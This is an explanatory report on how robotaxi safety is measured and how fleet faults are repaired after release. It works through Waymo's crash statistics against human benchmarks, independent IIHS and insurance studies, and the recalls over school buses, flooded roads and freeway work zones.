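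Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance given by the formula. But it drove those miles as a taxi service, after the decision to remove the driver, and with several versions of its software.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

The formula assumes that F stays the same for the whole distance. A software update can raise or lower F, and miles driven before the update provide no direct evidence about faults the update introduced.

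*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's driverless total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet added nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. If a developer replaced its software every three months, each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths over that distance, its record would show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

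Miles driven by earlier versions are still relevant, since most of the software usually carries over. One approach is to count them at a reduced weight. Suppose a new version has driven 50 million miles, its predecessors drove 221 million, and a reviewer counts each old mile as half a mile. The total is then about 160 million miles, which without a death would show a death rate below 1.9 per 100 million miles. But the weight of one half is a judgement about how much the update changed, and it can't be calculated from the crash record.

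Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its system. It argues that splitting them by version would make the statistics too weak, and that researchers who study automatic emergency braking also pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far. Waymo accepts that the safety of the next release is a separate question, which it answers with an internal review before each release.

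A new kind of road weakens the evidence in the same way. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo said in a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* that the recent incidents on one freeway, US 101, involved no collisions or injuries. A crash rate that included freeways would still not have counted them.

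### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers. Kusano and colleagues (2024) analyzed 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into 11 types. Waymo now applies the method to its whole record and updates the results on its website.

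| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo (or, for humans, the driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These outcomes count harm to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. The Waymo figures come from the reports that federal rules require. For the most severe category, Waymo also requests the police report and counts the crash only if the police recorded a death or a suspected serious injury. The figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. This makes the two sets of figures comparable, but it omits any crash that a Waymo caused between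 other people.

Waymo shows 95% confidence intervals as error bars, which can be approximated from the counts. There were about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark, so the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The most severe category had only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected, so the range is wider, from about 85% to 99%. These ranges account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, which are probably the larger uncertainty.

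The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, on the types of road Waymo uses, in the counties where it operates. The first of Waymo's two adjustments accounts for unreported injury crashes, which federal researchers estimate are 32% of all injury crashes. Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

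The other adjustment is for place. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so Waymo weights the human rates by its own mileage:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *i*) × (human crash rate in area *i*)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their city average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving there, the human average weighted to match is 6.2. A fleet with 3.2 crashes per million miles would equal the first benchmark but have just over half the crash rate of the second. The second comparison is fairer, but its result depends on how well the areas match. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers comes as annual averages.

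The improvement varies widely by type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, it predicts 169, and Waymo had 88. A careful driver can avoid most conflicts at an intersection but has much less influence over an inattentive driver behind.

### What an independent count found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of robotaxis and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The study accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi data instead of adjusting the human figures. All three authors read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police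 if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, even when doubtful cases were included.

Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Human and robotaxi miles were spread differently across the four cities, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a 67% reduction.

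Some of the detailed results are less favorable to Waymo. Its rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and it was 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, although the interval runs from about a third of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's own, much longer record shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

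The human benchmark for San Francisco is far less certain than its error bars suggest. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there for its cars and 6.71 for human drivers. The corresponding figures from Teoh and colleagues are 0.31 and 1.27. Waymo's rate is lower in both comparisons, by 90% and 76%, but the two human rates differ by a factor of five. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. The two comparisons also cover different periods.

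### Objections and replies

Some critics think the robotaxi record is too short. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, wrote that the IIHS result holds if readers "squint real hard". IIHS did compare 50 million robotaxi miles with 222 billion human ones, but that imbalance is not a weakness. The uncertainty in the ratio of two crash rates is roughly

√(1/crashes in the first group + 1/crashes in the second group)

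With counts of 64 and 900,509 crashes, this is 12.5%, and almost all of it comes from the 64. Waymo makes the same point with older figures of its own, in which 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles would be significantly fewer than the human number even if the human record covered only 10 million miles. Small counts are a problem when the record is divided by city or crash type, as with the three cyclists.

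A stronger objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car without occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all companies' driverless cars. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes that met a severity test, and in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an open airbag fell by as much as crashes with an injury. That is a good answer. Having fewer people on board is also a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

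Jang's method compares the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes, so it doesn't need mileage and can include companies that keep theirs private. However, it can't measure how often a company's cars crash. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few in which one vehicle turned across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they were the car in front about eight times as often as the car behind, while human-driven cars were in each position equally often.

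Jang also found evidence that the companies' crash descriptions can mislead. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to the operators' choice of wording. The IIHS team relied on the same kind of description, so the low share of crashes it attributed to a robotaxi striking another vehicle deserves some caution.

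The comparison group is also open to dispute. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated, but if it were half the average, an 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. Professional drivers would be another sensible comparison, but Waymo says no public data covers them across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles by then. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

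### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Liability claims also leave out many crashes for which the insured driver was not responsible, so they come closer to measuring fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

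A second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* reports that it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. But the bodily injury result is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo also took part in both studies.

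According to the insurers' trade association NAMIC, insurers need credible data on how often losses occur, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A robotaxi could have few crashes and still be expensive to insure if each crash damages costly sensors.

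### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant one. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts all deaths regardless of fault. The relevant distance is therefore at least 435 million miles, which Waymo had not reached by June 2026.

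According to the IIHS figures, human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two vehicles counts once for each vehicle. At the human drivers' rate, Waymo would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes during the 50 million miles of the study. It had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had a one in three chance of having none.

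Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to six. Waymo's most severe category contains about three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 2% chance of one or fewer fatal crashes, and a 15% chance of three or fewer. The comparison is too generous to Waymo because the IIHS rate includes faster roads than most of those Waymo drives on. Waymo also leaves crashes out of this category when it can't get the police report. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths than human drivers would have caused, but doesn't prove it.

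Indirect evidence suggests the same. Most deaths occur in severe crashes, which have fallen sharply. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of known human errors can't reveal deaths from errors that only a robotaxi would make.

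### Two misleading counts

By November 19, 2026, California had recorded 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles that year, and Waymo's cars were in 536 of them. Land Line, which reports the count, gives no mileage, so the count doesn't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often per mile than other companies' cars. Waymo runs by far the largest fleet. If it drove 94% of the autonomous miles, it would be in about 94% of the crashes even if all companies drove equally well. A rising count can mislead for the same reason. According to the Los Angeles Times, crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the rate per million miles fell. For example, if a fleet has three times as many crashes but drives five times as far, its crash rate falls by 40%.

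Coverage of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin has made the opposite mistake, giving a mileage figure but using a human crash rate that counts something different. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, divides roughly 500,000 miles by nine crashes between July and November 2025 and gets one crash per 55,000 miles. The article compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes Tesla look nine times worse.

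The human figure counts crashes, while Tesla's counts vehicles in crashes. When two human drivers collide, the national statistics record one crash but include the miles of both cars. Waymo explains that the US rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second number is the right comparison for Tesla's 18 per million miles, and it makes Tesla's rate five to six times the human rate rather than nine.

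Tesla also has to report crashes that many human drivers would never mention to the police. To allow for this, Jacobs offers an alternative human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles. If those crashes also involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, human drivers are in 9 crashes per million miles, and Tesla's rate is twice that. Even this comparison may be unfair, since one of Tesla's nine crashes happened in a parking lot, and police statistics usually leave those out. Sorting the crashes as IIHS did would help, but Tesla redacts most of the descriptions.

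The corrections don't show that Tesla's cars are safe to drive without a human. An employee was on board to intervene, so the cars might have crashed more often without one. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas, in 2025* counts 14 crashes by January 2026. Two of them caused minor injuries, which is too few to establish an injury rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

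### Making the traffic dangerous on purpose

Accelerated testing makes events that are rare in ordinary traffic happen more often. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic instead of the tested car. The simulated drivers learned when to cut in or brake to make a crash likely. Almost every moment of ordinary traffic is uneventful, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The algorithm therefore learned only from situations where a driver's choice could affect safety.

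Crashes in such traffic are far too frequent to be taken at face value, so each one gets a weight:

crash probability per drive ≈ (1/N) Σ (1 if drive *i* crashed, otherwise 0) × p(i)/q(i)

N is the number of test drives, p(i) is the probability that real traffic would have behaved as it did on drive *i*, and q(i) is the same probability for the trained traffic. Suppose real drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 100,000 drives, and the trained traffic makes it once in ten. Each crash that follows gets a weight of 0.0001. If 1,000 test drives contain 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or two crashes per million drives. Observing 20 crashes in ordinary traffic would take about ten million drives.

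Feng and colleagues tested a real car this way on two tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They report that the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. Even the lower figure would reduce 275 million miles of test driving to 275,000.

As with training on extra dangerous situations, the result depends on knowing how common those situations are on real roads. More testing won't reveal an error in p, the model of how people drive, and a danger the model leaves out, such as a passenger opening a door, adds nothing to the result. The test also feeds the simulated vehicles to the car's software as data, so it doesn't show whether the car's cameras would have detected them. Accelerated testing is best suited to finding out how a car handles known kinds of bad driving before anyone rides in it. The assumed frequencies then have to be checked against road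 data.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop-controlled intersection when the girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo, approaching at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its right front corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

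Waymo defends its car by comparing it with a model of a fully attentive human driver. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company says that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 mph in the same situation. At 14 mph, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy.

The claim is plausible as far as reaction time goes. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, while the model human braked for only 1.3 metres. The human therefore began to brake 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. An attentive person could easily be that much slower to react than a computer.

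But the comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, and investigators question that approach speed. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough, given the school and the young pedestrians. Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. Under the same assumptions, a car braking at the same point from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. A human driver who had slowed to below 12 mph on seeing the school traffic would also have stopped in time, despite reacting 0.3 seconds later.

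These calculations treat the girl's position as fixed, although a slower car would have arrived later, when she might have been somewhere else. They still show why a model that differs from the car only in reaction time is a poor way to judge the car's caution. Waymo's car may have handled the emergency better than an attentive driver would have, but been less able than a careful driver to avoid it. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not finished its investigation.

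### What the law requires

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The first requirement is stricter than being safer than the average driver, because that average includes bad drivers. The Act doesn't specify a number of crashes per mile, so the authorities still have to decide how to measure a careful and competent driver. The government plans to have the full authorisation scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

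The United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply when they approve new vehicles, take a similar approach. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. An active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For cases where another car cuts in, the regulation offers a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. This model is precise enough to test, but like Waymo's, it mostly describes how to respond to danger that has already appeared.

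In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on auditing the developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, along with track tests, road tests and reporting after release. An auditor can ask why a car approaches a school at a particular speed, which can't be learned from a crash rate. But the developer writes the safety case and holds most of the evidence, which weakens the audit.

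US federal law sets no driving test for automated cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The company mostly decides whether its software drives well enough to be released. Waymo bases this decision on its own safety case, which aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk".

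States can be stricter. California requires a permit before a company may run cars without a driver, and can restrict the permit afterwards. Its motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after finding that the company's cars posed an "imminent hazard" to construction workers. The department did not have to show that the cars crashed more often than human drivers, and it will keep the restriction until Waymo supplies sufficient evidence that they can drive on freeways safely.

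## Finding and repairing failures after release

California's freeway ban came five months after Waymo recalled its fleet for the same kind of mistake, driving into work zones. Testing before release always misses some faults, so a developer needs a way to repair cars that already carry passengers and to tell whether the repair worked.

After release, the developer detects a failure, restricts where or when the cars drive, reproduces the failure in simulation, changes the software, tests the new version for new faults, releases it, and checks on the road that the failure has stopped. Since September 2025, Waymo has gone through much of this cycle publicly for failures involving school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones. In all three cases, its cars failed in a similar way after the first countermeasure.

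### How the repair cycle works

Crashes are fairly easy to detect because they leave damage and trigger federal reports. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone leaves no trace unless somebody records it. Waymo monitors its own cars, but outsiders supplied much of the evidence of these violations. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, which could mean that the cars drove better there or that fewer cameras were recording.

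The reason for restricting the cars before repairing them is clear from a simple product:

expected failures per week = (risky encounters per week) × (chance of mishandling one)

A restriction takes effect within hours, because the company only has to keep its cars away from the danger. New software makes the cars less likely to fail when they encounter the danger, but it usually takes weeks.

Engineers first try to reproduce the failure by running the faulty software in a simulated copy of the scene. Once it fails there, they can change the software and run the scene again. If the repaired version passes, that is evidence the repair worked only because the faulty version failed in the same simulation.

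After retraining a network to fix one fault, engineers also have to check for new faults in how it handles other situations. A neural network's behavior all depends on the same parameters, so extra training on school buses can change how the car reacts to fire engines or delivery vans. A sensible test is to run the old and new versions on a large collection of ordinary scenes and examine every scene in which they act differently.

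The road check needs enough encounters to be informative. Suppose the old software failed at one in 200 stopped school buses. A new version that is no better would still get through 600 encounters without a failure about 5% of the time, since (1 − 1/200)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Only 50 encounters without a failure provide very little evidence of a repair, because the old software would do the same 78% of the time.

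### One driver in thousands of cars

When a human driver misreads a road sign, other drivers usually don't make the same mistake. Waymo's cars share their driving software, so they also share its faults. In its recall filings about how its cars drove around school buses, flooded roads and work zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

Suppose 1,000 drivers pass a confusing row of traffic cones each night, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into the closed lane. If they are different people who err independently, an average of one per night drives in, and more than five almost never do. Now suppose the drivers are copies of one program, the cone layout changes every night, and one layout in 1,000 confuses the program. On average, no cars drive in on 999 nights out of 1,000, and all 1,000 do on the other night. Both groups average one error per night,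 but the identical cars show no errors until they all fail on the same night.

Real fleets fall in between, because cars approach at different speeds and in different light. But Waymo's work-zone failures came in clusters, with five cars failing on one day in April 2026 and seven on one day in May.

Shared software also makes repair much faster. An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that about 98% of drivers cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second citation. Waymo had 24 citations. The comparison is a little unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than one commuter does. But an update can correct every robotaxi, including those in cities where nobody has noticed the fault, whereas a citation corrects at most one human driver.

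Under US law, a recall is the formal process for correcting a safety defect, and it doesn't require anyone to bring a car to a garage. Waymo, which owns its fleet, had finished installing its school-bus repair more than three weeks before it filed the recall. The work-zone recall of June 2026 was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and earlier recalls covered low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles.

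### Staying put for a school bus, or getting out of its way

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is extended. Waymo's software had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This aim can conflict with the duty to stop, because a car waiting for children to board has to stay where it is even if it seems to be in the bus's way.

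In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a conflict between yielding to a school bus and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

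The features for getting out of the way had existed for some time, but the behavior appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Suppose, for example, that the car moves off whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. If the old prediction method gave 30% for a typical stopped school bus and the new one gives 60%, the car will now move off even though the rule hasn't changed. Engineers who tested each part separately could have missed the fault.

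Waymo does not say in the filing whether the prediction method or the ranking of the two aims was learned, so the case is not evidence that a badly designed reward caused the car's behavior, although conflicts between rewards can produce similar behavior.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On September 22, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. The company did not identify this as the first known case until later. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That month, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such events and found the cause. On October 30, the company decided to release a repair outside its normal schedule and updated the fleet in stages between November 5 and 17.

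With the new software, the car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for an active school bus. This is a better repair than correcting the prediction alone, because the car should now stay stopped even if the software wrongly predicts that the bus is about to pull away. Releasing the software in stages limited the damage that a faulty update could do, but the last cars to receive it kept the old fault for up to 12 days longer.

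On November 20, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). When CBS asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its low overall crash rates. These rates offer some support for keeping the cars on the road, since many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who crash more often. But they average over all driving, so they don't measure how safe children are near school buses.

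Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service or keep driving with a documented fault. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. That would have kept the service running during school hours, at a cost that seems modest for one city and a few weeks.

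### What happened after the school-bus repair

Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district reported a 20th citation as of December 1, then violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. Allowing for holidays, that is roughly one per school week, compared with about one and a half before the update, but the counts are too small to establish whether the cars had improved.

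In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. More violations followed. On December 19, a Waymo appeared to slow without stopping completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Waymo called the parking-lot session data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", so the company may never have meant it as a final check. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that surrounds a school bus on a busy street.

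The best-documented later case involves remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car still does the driving. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the case. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

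The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

The November repair may have worked as designed in this case. It keeps the car stationary for a bus with active signals, but the assistant had just told the car that the signals were off. This is an inference, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

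A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait unnecessarily, perhaps for a minute, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be about to cross. A safer design would accept "Yes" from one assistant but require a second assistant to confirm "No". If each assistant were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 requests. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear video will often make the same mistake. The extra requests would also lengthen the queue on a day like the San Francisco power cut. California's new rules set standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

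Audacy reports that another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25. On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency had found that most known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

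NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true. The period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. If NHTSA knew of 20 incidents from the three months before the repair and 30 from the 12 months after it, most would have happened after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60%.

If Waymo's statement is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The period from April to early November included roughly 20 school weeks. Even at a quarter of the winter rate, about five violations would have followed, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket. The improvement could also have come from routes that avoid school buses or from better remote assistance, rather than better driving software.

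### A restriction while the repair is unfinished

Waymo's response to flooded roads shows how quickly a company can restrict its fleet. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Entering deep water can make a car lose control.

The same day, Waymo excluded conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads from its operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All 3,791 affected vehicles had this interim remedy by the end of the day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on May 6.

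This kind of restriction doesn't change what the car does when it reaches deep water, so it works only if the company can predict where water will collect. Flash floods often appear in places that no map marks. About two weeks after the filing, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The interim restriction had evidently not kept every car out of floodwater. Suspending service in all four cities was cruder, but it did not depend on predicting which streets would flood.

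### Freeway work zones, from April to November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Mistakes there are more dangerous than on city streets because cars travel faster, and in work zones the people at risk are often on foot. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with the California regulator's statements in November.

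| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
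| June 16 | Waymo starts to install the new software |
| June 25 | Freeway service begins to resume |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The Bay Area incidents in May may have happened because the software failed to recognise the work zone, because it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that his car sped up among construction signs and lights in May while police chased it. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

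The June repair addressed both causes. Waymo improved the software's recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when the software detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a good backup because a car that has dropped from 65 to 25 mph has only 15% of its original kinetic energy, but it also depends on the software noticing some sign of a work zone. Waymo also added measures outside the driving software, including better information about planned closures and more help from remote assistants for cars that have already entered a work zone.

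California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stressed that the November incidents happened despite the earlier restriction and these corrections. Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt on US 101 is weak reassurance, because three harmless entries are almost no evidence of how likely a car is to hit a worker. Even if each entry had a 50% chance of ending in a collision, there would be no collision in any of the three about one time in eight.

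The repair may still have helped. Waymo's filing describes 13 cars entering work zones within six weeks in April and May, while the DMV's statements mention three in the four and a half months after service resumed. These counts can't be usefully compared because the public doesn't know whether they include every entry, or how many work zones the cars passed correctly. The three later cars, all near Burlingame, also entered the same closure, so their entries are closer to one failure than to three.

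The incident on Interstate 280 may be a different fault. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, and drivers have to understand not to pass, even if there are no cones or signs. A repair that improved only the recognition of cones would not have prevented this incident. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco as saying that automated cars often "can't understand context". He also said the data shows that they are safer than human drivers.

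California's order covers only driverless cars on freeways in the state, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides throughout the US. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Stopping everywhere was consistent with the cars sharing software, since those in Phoenix and Miami presumably had the same weakness. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but as of November 20 it had not announced when driverless freeway rides would resume.

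The DMV will review the case once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and CBS News. The DMV is asking for more than proof that the cars would now handle the closure near Burlingame.

### Whether a repair removed the cause

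Engineers can fix a particular failure but leave its cause in place. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo improved its cars' awareness of freeway closures, which should help when a road agency announces a closure in advance. A month later, other Waymo cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. The improvement may have worked as intended, but the fleet still couldn't reliably recognise a work zone or give it the right priority.

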